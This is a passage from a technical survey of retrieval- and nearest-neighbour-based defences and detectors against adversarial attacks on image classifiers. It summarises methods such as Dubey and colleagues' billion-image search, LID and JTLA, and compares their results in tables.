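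2. Another network, φ, computes features for x and for each neighbour.
3. The system scores each neighbour by β_k = φ(x′_k)ᵀ U φ(x), where U is a matrix of trained weights.
4. A softmax turns the scores into weights: α_k = exp(β_k) / Σ_j exp(β_j).
5. The classifier g receives the weighted average P(x) = Σ_k α_k φ(x′_k) in place of φ(x).

The weighted averages that such weights can produce form the convex hull of the neighbours' feature vectors. For three neighbours, this is a triangle with one neighbour at each corner. Finding the point of the hull closest to φ(x) would take too much computation, so the network learns weights that lead to correct classification, a method called attention. If all ten neighbours are pandas, the classifier receives a blend of panda features wherever the attacker has moved the input's features. The attacker can still influence which neighbours are chosen and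 how they are weighted.

Local mixup addresses adversarial examples on the manifold. Zhao and Cho blend the neighbours' features with random weights and train the classifier to output the same blend of their labels. If the weights are 0.5 and 0.3 for two pandas and 0.2 for a bear, the target is 80% panda and 20% bear. This is meant to make the classifier's output change smoothly within the hull, with no regions of error between stored examples.

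Ordinary backpropagation can train φ, U and g together, because every step except the search is differentiable. On ImageNet, Zhao and Cho kept φ fixed to save time. Their search covered the training set on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a separate set of 531,000 images on SVHN.

Zhao and Cho tested two scenarios. In the direct attack, the attacker has access to everything except the search engine and its images. In what they call the retrieval attack, the attacker has φ′ and the ordinary classifier originally trained with it, and builds adversarial examples against that classifier. The table gives accuracy under the retrieval attack, at the largest change tested for each attack, with K = 10 and local mixup. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The third column converts Zhao and Cho's distance measure into a root-mean-square change per pixel, as a share of the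 full pixel range. ImageNet figures are top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the five most likely labels.

| Dataset | Attack | Pixel change | Ordinary network | Retrieval-augmented network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 0 | 85.2% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 2.0% | 4.2% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 0.9% | 2.6% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 0.9% | 0.3% | 71.3% |
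| SVHN | none | 0 | 95.5% | 92.5% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 2.8% | 21.6% | 43.5% |
| SVHN | BIM | 1.4% | 11.2% | 65.5% |
| SVHN | DeepFool | 1.4% | 4.3% | 84.1% |
| ImageNet | none | 0 | 89.0% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 2.0% | 11.7% | 14.7% |
| ImageNet | BIM | 0.6% | 1.8% | 17.7% |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 0.6% | 0.2% | 35.7% |

Retrieval improves accuracy in every attack setting listed, but much less on ImageNet, where it also lowers clean accuracy by 11 points. Under BIM on ImageNet, accuracy falls from 77.3% to 17.7% as the pixel change rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. The DeepFool results are weaker evidence about robustness. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy against DeepFool barely changes as the permitted perturbation grows, probably because DeepFool stops once it has fooled the classifier it targets. DkNN's high accuracy against Carlini-Wagner had the same cause.

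Despite its name, the retrieval attack is designed to make an ordinary classifier wrong, and any change in the neighbours is a side effect. Zhao and Cho also believe that the search adds robustness because an attacker cannot differentiate through it. That would hinder only gradient attacks, so it cannot explain why their network held up best against the Boundary attack, which uses no gradients and observes only the final decision.

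Zhao and Cho attribute most of the robustness to another factor, the stability of the search. When they attacked a photograph of a fish strongly enough to fool an ordinary network, the search returned different images, but most still showed fish. They add that a search on raw pixels would be even more stable but less accurate on clean images.

*Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks against Adversarial Examples* (Zhao and Cho, 2019), a later version, added stronger attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack was effective against the network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Retrieving more images than needed and using a random subset helped greatly on both datasets, but on ImageNet the random subset did worse as the attack grew stronger. Under PGD on ImageNet, accuracy was 25.9%, or 28.4% with the random subset, while an undefended network scored 3.1%. Simply averaging the network's predictions over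 many crops of the attacked image scored 41.5%.

### Searching billions of photographs

Dubey and colleagues removed the special training and enlarged the database. Their defence classifies the neighbours with an ordinary network and averages the results. In their main experiments, the network is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They ran it on every stored image in advance and saved the softmax outputs, so a new input needs one pass through the network to get its features, a search that takes milliseconds, and an average over K = 50 saved outputs.

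Because the network supplies the predictions, the stored images need no class labels. This makes web photographs usable, and the databases range from about a million images to 50 billion:

- **IG-50B-All** contains 50 billion public images chosen at random from a social media site.
- **IG-1B-Targeted** contains a billion images from the same site, each with at least one of 1,500 hashtags that match ImageNet's classes.
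- **YFCC-100M** is a public collection of 100 million Flickr images.
- **IN-1.3M** is the ImageNet training set, with about 1.28 million images.

The features come from conv_5_1, a late layer of ResNet-50 that produces 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 values, or 100,352 numbers per image. Dubey and colleagues averaged each map to a single number, leaving 2,048. They then reduced these to 256 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which images vary most. At four bytes per number, a billion images would need about a terabyte, and 50 billion about 51 terabytes, so the researchers used a more compact version of the features for the largest database, with a different pooling method and less precise numbers.

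### Weighting the neighbours

Some neighbours belong to none of the classes. The network's softmax output for such an image tends to be spread over many labels, so Dubey and colleagues tried giving more weight to neighbours that the network classifies confidently. If s is a neighbour's softmax output over C classes, and ŝ is the same list sorted from largest to smallest, the three schemes are:

- **Uniform:** w = 1/K.
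- **Entropy-based:** w = |log C + Σ_c s_c log s_c|. This is zero if all the classes are equally likely and largest if one class has all the probability.
- **Diversity-based:** w = Σ (ŝ₁ − ŝ_m)^P, summed over m = 2, …, M + 1. This adds up the gaps between the top class and the next M classes, after raising each gap to the power P. Dubey and colleagues set M = 20 and P = 3.

The example below has three neighbours and three classes, with M reduced to 2. One neighbour is clearly a panda. The other two are unclear images for which the network scores bus slightly higher than dog.

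| | Panda | Bus | Dog | Entropy weight | Diversity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.704 | 1.228 |
| Neighbour 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.243 | 0.091 |
| Neighbour 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.243 | 0.091 |
| Uniform average | 0.33 | **0.35** | 0.32 | | |
| Entropy-weighted average | **0.55** | 0.23 | 0.21 | | |
| Diversity-weighted average | **0.79** | 0.11 | 0.10 | | |

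Uniform weighting predicts "bus" because the two unclear images together outweigh the clear one. The clear image counts about three times as much as each unclear one under entropy weighting, and about 13 times as much under diversity weighting, so both predict "panda". Softmax confidence is unreliable on attacked images, but here it is computed on stored photographs that the attacker has not altered. A neighbour that the model misclassifies with high confidence still gets a high weight, and none of the three schemes uses a neighbour's distance from the input.

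Diversity weighting raised accuracy with IG-1B-Targeted from 41.5% to 46.2% in the gray-box setting described below. It made almost no difference with the ImageNet training set, perhaps because every image there belongs to one of the classes.

### Results on ImageNet

Dubey and colleagues measure a perturbation by its normalised ℓ2 distance, ‖x* − x‖₂ / ‖x‖₂, where x* is the attacked image. Their main results use a distance of 0.06. If the pixels of an image have a root-mean-square value of 0.5, this allows a root-mean-square change of 0.03, or about 8 on the 0–255 scale.

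Dubey and colleagues use a PGD attack with ten steps. In their gray-box setting, the attacker has the same ResNet-50 that the defence uses to classify images. In their black-box setting, the attacker builds the adversarial images on the smaller ResNet-18 and relies on them transferring to the ResNet-50. The attacker ignores the neighbour search in both settings. The table also includes other defences that Dubey and colleagues compared with theirs. The rows for their own defence use diversity weighting.

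| Defence | Clean | Gray-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| IG-50B-All | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |
| IG-1B-Targeted | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| YFCC-100M | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| IN-1.3M | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| Crop ensemble | 65.2% | 45.6% | 51.2% |
| Total variation minimisation | 63.5% | 33.8% | 59.7% |
| Image quilting | 41.4% | 37.9% | 61.8% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 55.7% | 27.9% | 34.8% |
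| Ensemble adversarial training | – | – | 5.1% |
| Zhao and Cho (on ResNet-18) | 60.9% | 25.9% | – |

With a database of a billion selected photographs, the defence raises gray-box accuracy from 3.8% to 46.2% but lowers accuracy on clean images by eight points. No other defence in the table does better in the gray-box setting or on clean images. However, its gray-box lead over the crop ensemble, which needs no database, is only 0.6 points. Two defences beat it in the black-box setting. Total variation minimisation rebuilds the image from some of its pixels while smoothing out small variations. Image quilting, the most accurate defence in that setting, replaces each small patch of the image with a similar patch from clean images, so it is also a nearest-neighbour method, but its clean accuracy is only 41.4%.

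The table can also be used to test the manifold hypothesis. If the search projected an attacked image back to its original position, it would find the same neighbours as for the clean image, and accuracy would be the same with and without the attack. With IG-1B-Targeted, accuracy is 22 points lower than on clean images in the gray-box setting and 9 points lower in the black-box setting, so the search often finds worse neighbours for attacked images.

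The two kinds of attacked image are the same distance from the original and fool the undefended network almost equally often, leaving it 3.8% and 4.6% accurate. But the neighbour defence copes much better with those built on ResNet-18 than with those built on ResNet-50. The features explain this difference, because the search uses ResNet-50 features and an attack built on ResNet-50 probably distorts them more. Distance from the manifold alone would not obviously explain it. Dubey and colleagues suggest making the network that computes the features less similar to the one that classifies.

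They also argue that such figures overstate the attacker's success. Many of the remaining errors are between similar classes, such as a golden retriever classified as a labrador, whereas someone who wants a prohibited image to pass as harmless needs a much larger change of class. This is a fair point about content moderation, and testing it would require attacks aimed at an unrelated class. Dubey and colleagues also designed attacks on the neighbour search itself, and these broke the defence when the attacker had the same database.

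### Which choices matter

Dubey and colleagues varied four parts of the design and found similar trends under PGD, FGSM and Carlini-Wagner.

**Number of neighbours.** Accuracy rose with K and levelled off at about 50. A billion-image database consistently did better than one of 100 million.

Dubey and colleagues compared features from four depths of ResNet-50. Later layers generally gave higher accuracy, but earlier layers lost less accuracy as the perturbation grew. This agrees with Papernot and McDaniel's claim that early layers resist attack. However, early features also respond to differences unrelated to an image's content, which lowers accuracy. Dubey and colleagues used the latest of the four layers for their main results and suggested combining several layers in future work.

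Accuracy grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images in the database, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Repeating the gain made between 100 million and one billion images would take ten billion images.

**Choice of images.** At the same size, databases selected by hashtag did 1 to 4 points better than random ones.

The largest database does not fit the log-linear trend. IG-50B-All has 50 times as many images as IG-1B-Targeted, but it scores 3.5 points lower in the gray-box setting and 9.6 points lower in the black-box setting. Its images were selected at random and its features are more compressed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Random selection accounts for perhaps 4 points, but if the trend continued, nearly six doublings in size should have more than made up for that. The compressed features are therefore the most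 likely cause of the shortfall.

### Retrieval with newer features

Later work supports the view that features matter at least as much as the number of images searched. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) classified ImageNet images by a vote of their nearest neighbours, using features from DINOv2, a Meta vision model trained on unlabelled images. It reached 83.6% accuracy searching only the ImageNet training set, while Dubey and colleagues reached 47.1% with the same images and 68.1% with a billion photographs. The paper weights the neighbour at rank i by 1/(2 + i), so that distant neighbours count for less. With this weighting, accuracy levelled off as more neighbours voted, whereas with equal votes it eventually fell.

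They also found that errors on ImageNet kept falling as the database grew to about a billion images, which were labelled by another classifier. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, the larger database raised accuracy from 62.8% to 73.7%. They also gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model the input along with its 50 labelled neighbours, and it reached 88.5% on ImageNet, compared with 69.6% without the neighbours. However, this lets the model use the input's own pixels, which a defence based on replacing the input is meant to prevent.

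Geirhos and colleagues wanted a classifier that people can update by adding or deleting images, and their main experiments include no deliberate attacks. Other recent systems have similar aims. *Memory-Modular Classification* (2025) searches about 0.7 million images and 0.2 million text items collected from the web for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Replacing this collection lets the classifier recognise new classes. *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based Clip Adaptation* (2026) uses DINOv2 features to improve CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. The system's memory holds earlier test images and the labels it predicted for them. If such a system accepted images from the public, an attacker could try to plant misleading neighbours in its memory.

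These features are vulnerable to attack despite their high accuracy on ordinary images. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports a white-box attack that changes an image to move its DINOv2 features as far as possible from the originals. Across the standard models, the average cosine similarity between the original and attacked features was between 0.03 and 0.12, and classification accuracy fell to 0.6% or less. The attack did not target a neighbour search, but the attacked features would have been almost useless for a search by cosine similarity. Adding a few trained inputs, called robustness tokens, to the model kept the similarity between 0.83 and 0.93 under attack and accuracy between 30.5% and 63.1%.

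*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) covers attacks on image search and notes that the attacker does not need the stored images. In its examples, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained CLIP model still retrieved images of the right subject, while two other image-similarity models did not. These examples don't measure accuracy, but they suggest that adversarial training can make neighbours more stable.

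Larger models can need fewer stored images, but they may be easier to disturb. Geirhos and colleagues found that the largest of three DINOv2 models needed about 70,000 stored images to match the accuracy of the smallest with 1.28 million. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested the same three sizes in a defended system that uses neighbours to find faults in photographs of manufactured objects. Under PGD at 8/255, the smallest model did best, by 6 to 13 points on a measure of how well the system separates faulty objects from sound ones. It was also the best on clean images, but its lead grew under attack. The suggested explanation is that deeper networks magnify small changes to the input.

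Only a few of the newer systems are meant as defences. One is *KNN-Defense* (Jamali, Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues, 2025), which applies Dubey and colleagues' method, including the three weighting schemes, to point clouds, the sets of points in space that laser scanners produce. It searches the training set using features from the classifier under attack. An attacker can delete the points that matter most to the classifier, and many defences cannot restore them, but a search can still find a complete object of the same kind. Against this attack, Jamali and colleagues report accuracy gains of 20.1% on one network and 3.4% to 7.7% on three others. All the attacks they list target the classifier, not the search.

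*Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) stores known attacks instead of clean photographs. It deals with adversarial patches, conspicuous stickers that fool a classifier wherever they appear in an image. The system divides the input into a grid, looks for stored patches that resemble any of the cells, and passes the matches to a vision-language model, which decides whether the image contains an attack. A database of clean photographs doesn't need examples of the attack, but this one is most useful against patches similar to those it already contains.

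Braakman (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmentation for Adversarial Robust Visual Classification*, tested a retrieval defence against a better-informed attacker. Every step of the method is differentiable, so a white-box attack can follow the gradient through the retrieval. The method, built on pretrained models, correctly classified 80.1% of clean ImageNet images and 64.7% under PGD. It was robust when the final step used only the retrieved examples and not the input's own features.

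Braakman's memory held only one or two images per class, or at most about 2,000. That is too few to approximate the manifold of natural images, and Dubey and colleagues had found that good results required hundreds of millions. The method is closer to comparing the input with a typical example of each class, so its robustness, if real, must come from something other than projection onto the manifold.

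Its accuracy also held up against stronger PGD attacks that reduced the accuracy of other defences. Either true robustness or a flattened gradient could explain this result. If a softmax gives one stored example nearly all the weight, small pixel changes barely alter the output, so PGD has little gradient to follow. Attacking the features directly, as in *Robustness Tokens*, would distinguish the two explanations, because that attack does not need a gradient from the retrieval step.

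## The case for neighbour statistics as a detector

Classifying an image by its neighbours lowers accuracy on clean images, by eight percentage points even with Dubey and colleagues' best database. A detector avoids most of this loss because the network still classifies every image, and the neighbours only help decide whether to reject it. They need to look different for attacked and normal images, but they don't have to indicate the right class. The remaining loss on clean images is the false positive rate, which the defender can choose.

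*Deep Latent Defence* (2019) is a simple detector of this kind that adapts DkNN's count of disagreeing neighbours. It flags an input if too many neighbours have labels that differ from the network's output. DkNN can give high credibility to an attacked image that still has the right neighbours, but the image stands out under this rule because its neighbours' labels differ from the network's wrong output.

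Other detectors use the neighbours' distances, or compare the neighbours with the training images that most influenced the prediction.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, ignore the neighbours' labels and use only their distances. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of images grows with distance from the input. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. In m dimensions the factor is 2^m, so the rate of growth reveals m:

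m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁).

For data, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) replaces volume with F(r), the probability that a random image lies within distance r of the input. LID is the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero, which equals m if F(r) is proportional to r^m.

In practice, the detector has only the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k to the k nearest neighbours. If F is proportional to r^m out to the farthest of them, a neighbour's distance r has density m·r^(m−1)/r_k^m. The log-likelihood of all k distances is then

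k ln m + (m − 1) Σ ln(r_i/r_k) − k ln r_k.

Its derivative with respect to m is k/m + Σ ln(r_i/r_k). Setting this to zero gives the estimator:

LID = −[(1/k) Σ ln(r_i/r_k)]⁻¹.

Ma and colleagues justify the power law with extreme value theory, which shows that the smallest distances in a sample approximately follow such a law under mild conditions.

| Neighbour distances | ln(r_i/r_k) | Mean | LID |
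|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 | −0.693, −0.223, 0 | −0.305 | 3.3 |
| 0.9, 0.95, 1.0 | −0.105, −0.051, 0 | −0.052 | 19 |

The farthest neighbour is at distance 1.0 in both rows, but LID is much higher when all the neighbours are almost equally far away. LID depends only on the ratios between distances, so doubling every distance would change neither result. LID therefore differs from measures of how crowded the input's surroundings are.

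Attacked images should have high LID because an attack can change every pixel, which tends to push the image off the surface on which normal images lie. For example, a point on a flat surface with neighbours 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 away has an LID of 2.0. If the point moves 0.5 straight up, the distances become 0.51, 0.54 and 0.58, and LID rises to 14. Ma and colleagues add that an attacked image probably has neighbours from several classes, which together span more dimensions than any one class.

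The detector estimates LID from a random minibatch of 100 normal training images, because searching the whole training set would be slow. It uses k = 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and k = 30 for SVHN. Estimates from such small samples are noisy, but the detector combines one from every layer, including the input and the softmax output. For the CIFAR-10 network, this gives 26 numbers per image. A logistic regression learns a weight for each number and classifies the image as attacked or not. Its training data include normal images, attacked images and images with random noise of the same size as the attack. The noisy images are labelled as normal so that the detector does not learn to flag harmless noise.

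The table shows detection AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. FGM is closely related to FGSM. One version of BIM stops once it has fooled the network, and the other always takes 50 steps. JSMA changes a few pixels by a large amount.

| Dataset | FGM | BIM, stops early | BIM, 50 steps | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.969 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.922 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.998 | 0.959 | 0.989 |
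| SVHN | 0.976 | 0.876 | 0.997 | 0.951 | 0.976 |

LID did better in all 15 cases than two earlier measures, whether those were used alone or combined. One was the density of normal images around the input, and the other was how much the network's output varies when some of its units are randomly switched off. LID was most effective against 50-step BIM, although DkNN was least accurate against BIM. Neighbours can therefore help detection even when they indicate the wrong class.

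On CIFAR-10, LID separated attacked images from normal ones only in the last few layers, and most clearly at the softmax output. There it may partly be detecting low confidence. If the network gives "cat" and "dog" similar probabilities, its output is about equally far from the outputs for confident cats and confident dogs. A minibatch of 100 has about ten of each, so the 20 nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance and LID is high. The Carlini-Wagner attack produces many such images, and Capelli and colleagues found that the plain softmax score also detects them well.

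### Neighbours that should support the prediction

*Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) compares the input's nearest neighbours with the training images that most support the network's prediction. For a normal image, the two sets should be largely the same. If an attack has forced the prediction, the supporting images may lie far from the input in feature space.

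They find the supporting images with influence functions, which estimate how the loss on an input x would change if training gave slightly more weight to a training image z:

I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradients are with respect to the network's weights, not the pixels, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The product −H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the weights would change if the network were retrained with more emphasis on z. Multiplying this by ∇L(x) gives the resulting change in the loss on x. The training image z supports the prediction if this value is negative and counts against it if the value is positive. The formula avoids retraining the network once for every training image.

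For each input, the detector selects the M most helpful and M most harmful training images, with M between 10 and 500. It finds each image's distance from the input and its rank among the input's neighbours, where rank 1 is the nearest. A logistic regression trained on normal and attacked images then classifies the input as normal or attacked.

Cohen and colleagues tested six attacks on ResNet-34 networks and compared their detector with DkNN, LID and the Mahalanobis detector, which models each class as a Gaussian distribution. The table shows AUC for three of the attacks.

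| Dataset | Attack | DkNN | LID | Mahalanobis | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.975 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.969 | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.868 | 0.932 | 0.947 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | DeepFool | 0.767 | 0.516 | 0.621 | 0.772 |
| CIFAR-100 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.938 | 0.678 | 0.744 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 0.738 | 0.737 | 0.785 | 0.966 |
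| SVHN | DeepFool | 0.911 | 0.939 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 0.952 | 0.958 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| SVHN | PGD | 0.791 | 0.801 | 0.945 | 0.962 |

The influence-function detector has the highest AUC in every row, with its largest lead against PGD on CIFAR-100. LID works well with ten classes, but with 100 classes it is close to chance against DeepFool. The DkNN figures come from a logistic regression on DkNN's p-values, using only the last hidden layer. Cohen and colleagues report that using all the layers gave very poor results, which counts against the theory that comparing layers exposes an attack.

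They also tested which measurements matter, using the DeepFool attack on CIFAR-10 and the last hidden layer. Distance to the helpful images alone gave an AUC of 0.998, the same to three decimals as all the measurements together. The ranks of the helpful images alone gave 0.983. The detector therefore depends mostly on the input's distance from the images that support its label, and the comparison with the nearest neighbours adds little. A defender could replace the logistic regression with a threshold on that distance.

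The main obstacle is speed, because the method has to compute the influence of every training image on every new input. To make their experiments feasible, Cohen and colleagues considered only a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training images when they tested the detector, and they say real-time use would need much faster computation.

### Testing the neighbours' labels

DkNN counts how many neighbours disagree with a label but ignores what those neighbours' labels are. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, present a detector called JTLA that also uses those labels. Images that a network classifies as cats often have a few dogs among their neighbours but rarely trucks, so two truck neighbours are more suspicious than two dog neighbours.

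At each layer, JTLA uses normal images to estimate the probability π_i that a neighbour has label i when the network predicts a given class. It then compares these probabilities with the counts k_i among the input's k neighbours, using a likelihood-ratio statistic:

T = Σ_i k_i ln(k_i / (k·π_i)).

T is zero if the counts match the expected counts, and it grows as they diverge. The example below uses ten neighbours of an image that the network classifies as a cat, with probabilities of 0.8 for cat, 0.15 for dog and 0.05 for truck.

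| | Cats | Dogs | Trucks | Neighbours that disagree | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Image A | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.58 |
| Image B | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.77 |
| Image C | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 15.3 |

Images A and B have the same number of disagreeing neighbours, but T is almost five times as high for B.

A given value of T may be ordinary at an early layer but extreme at a late one, so JTLA converts it to a p-value, the share of comparable normal images with a T at least as high at that layer. Fisher's method can then combine the layers by adding the logarithms of their p-values. Four independent p-values of 0.1, none remarkable alone, combine to about 0.02. The layers' p-values are not independent, because every layer processes the same image. Even so, Fisher's method did as well as or better than the alternatives, including one designed for dependent p-values,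 in most tests.

JTLA repeats the calculation for every class the image might really belong to. An attacked image should look unusual for its predicted class ĉ but typical of some other class, so the final score compares the two. With q(c) as the combined p-value for class c, it is

score = ln[max_{c≠ĉ} q(c) / q(ĉ)].

The defender sets the threshold on held-out normal images to give an acceptable false positive rate, such as 1%, so this step requires no attacked images.

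The false positive rate matters a lot when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks with a 5% false positive rate. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 90 attacks and 4,995 normal images, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. AUC can hide this problem because it also includes performance at false positive rates that no one would accept. Raghuram and colleagues therefore report a partial AUC that covers only false positive rates below 20%.

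They tested JTLA on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 against FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. To make detection hard, they used a PGD budget of only 1/255 and a Carlini-Wagner confidence margin of zero. The table shows results for the version that uses Fisher's method. Average precision summarises the share of flagged images that are real attacks across all thresholds.

| Dataset | Attack | Average precision | Partial AUC |
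|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.771 | 0.779 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.966 | 0.938 |
| SVHN | PGD | 0.738 | 0.803 |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 0.963 | 0.921 |

JTLA did better than five other detectors, including DkNN, LID and the Mahalanobis detector, in almost all of the JTLA paper's main comparisons. LID did poorly in nearly all of them, despite its strong results in Ma and colleagues' tests.

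The benefit of using several layers depended on the attack. Against PGD on SVHN, average precision was 0.635 with the last layer alone and 0.738 with all layers. Against Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, the last layer alone did as well as all layers, which fits that attack's focus on the network's final scores.

### The Mahalanobis detector

The Mahalanobis detector does not need to store or search any images. At each layer, it estimates a mean feature vector μ for each class and a single covariance matrix Σ that all the classes share, which describes how feature vectors spread around their class means. The squared distance from a feature vector z to the class is

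d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The detector measures distance relative to the normal spread in each direction. If normal images have a standard deviation of about 0.1 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 0.5 is five standard deviations in the first and half of one in the second. The detector computes the distance to the nearest class at each layer and uses these distances as inputs to a logistic regression.

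This method takes much less computation than a neighbour search, and in Cohen and colleagues' tests it beat LID in eight of the nine comparisons shown above. Its weakness is that it assumes each class follows a single Gaussian distribution. Raghuram and colleagues doubt that this holds in the middle layers, where activations are often non-negative and a class can form several clusters. The features there also have very many dimensions, which makes the covariance hard to estimate. Neighbour methods make no assumption about the shape of a class's distribution.

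A few corrupted examples in the normal data can also distort the mean and covariance. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) address this weakness in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*. One version of their method fits the Gaussian only to the most tightly grouped subset of examples, and another discards individual suspicious feature values. They also apply the method to machine-written text, hallucinations and watermarks.

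### Training on known attacks or on normal data only

LID, the influence-function detector and the Mahalanobis detector learn from attacked images, while JTLA learns only from normal ones. A detector trained on attacked images learns which layers and measurements matter, but it may also learn features specific to one attack.

Ma and colleagues trained detectors on FGM images alone and tested them on other attacks. On CIFAR-10, LID's AUC fell from 0.989 to 0.933 against Carlini-Wagner and from 0.998 to 0.916 against 50-step BIM, which is still good. A detector based on the variability of the network's output did far worse, with an AUC of 0.027 against 50-step BIM. It almost always rated the attacked images as more normal than the normal ones, because BIM had pushed them so far into the wrong class that the network's output hardly varied.

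Yun and colleagues later found larger drops when they trained detectors on other attacks instead of the one the detectors would face. Besides LID, they tested the latent neighbourhood graph, a 2021 detector that builds a graph from the input's neighbours. Square Attack changes the image by random search, without using gradients.

| Detector | Dataset | Attack | AUC, attack seen in training | AUC, attack new |
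|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood graph | CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.914 | 0.631 |
| Neighbourhood graph | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 0.840 | 0.585 |
| Neighbourhood graph | ImageNet | PGD | 0.984 | 0.896 |
| LID | CIFAR-10 | Square | 0.859 | 0.662 |
| LID | ImageNet | FGSM | 0.992 | 0.903 |
| LID | ImageNet | PGD | 0.981 | 0.526 |

On ImageNet, LID detected PGD images almost perfectly when it had been trained on them, but did little better than guessing when it had not. A detector's high scores on attacks it was trained on are therefore a poor guide to how it will do against others.

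Training only on normal data avoids this drop but does not ensure a good detector. DkNN scored 0.512 against PGD on CIFAR-10 whether or not PGD was in the training data. Training on examples of the anomaly can help a great deal. In Raghuram and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar images instead of attacks, JTLA did worse than the Mahalanobis detector, which had trained on other unfamiliar images.

Detectors fitted to normal data also depend on normal images staying the same. Yun and colleagues set their detector's threshold for a 5% false positive rate and measured 5.58% on new images from the same source. Such a threshold could flag too many normal images after severe changes in the images, but recalibrating on the changed images brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

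### Detectors that compare an image with itself

Several recent detectors look for inconsistencies in how the network processes a single image, so they don't search stored images. Yun and colleagues combine their test of how well the last layer predicts the middle ones with a test of how stable the output is. For the stability test, they apply a few slight transformations, chosen to barely change the network's output on normal images. They treat an image as suspicious if its output changes a lot relative to the change in its middle-layer features.

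The table compares the AUC of the combined detector, fitted to normal images only, with that of DkNN. The comparison uses a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Attack | DkNN | Yun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.616 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 0.521 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Square | 0.595 | 0.960 |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 0.892 | 0.976 |
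| ImageNet | PGD | 0.780 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 0.689 | 0.912 |

These results challenge the case for nearest neighbours because they suggest a detector can do very well without a search. The size of the gap is less certain. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, DkNN scored 0.87 in Cohen and colleagues' tests but only 0.51 in Yun and colleagues'. The two groups used different networks and attack settings, and they turned DkNN into a detector in different ways. Each group was also comparing DkNN with its own method.

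BEYOND, a 2024 detector that Yun and colleagues used as a baseline, creates neighbours from the input image by making altered copies of it. It then uses a separate network, trained without labels, to check whether the copies are consistent with the original. It scored about 0.99 against all five attacks on CIFAR-10 without training on attacked images. However, the extra network had almost 12 times as many parameters as the classifier it protected, while Yun and colleagues' detector added about 1.5 times as many.

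*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) builds a graph whose nodes are the features of one image at four layers of the network, with links based on cosine similarity. A small neural network, trained on data that include PGD images, learns which patterns indicate an attack. The paper mainly examines how replacing the classifier affects a detector. Using the old detector directly on a new classifier gave an average AUC of 0.30, worse than guessing, because the new network's features were arranged differently. Adapting these features to the old detector raised the AUC to 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a new detector trained from scratch. With only 1% of the training data, training from scratch was better.

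Vashagh and Razavi-Far's final results all come from attacks that try to fool the classifier and the detector at once, so they can't be compared with the other scores above, which come from attacks aimed only at the classifier. The papers led by Yun, Ma, Cohen and Raghuram report adaptive tests separately.

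## The case for training the feature space so that its neighbours can be trusted

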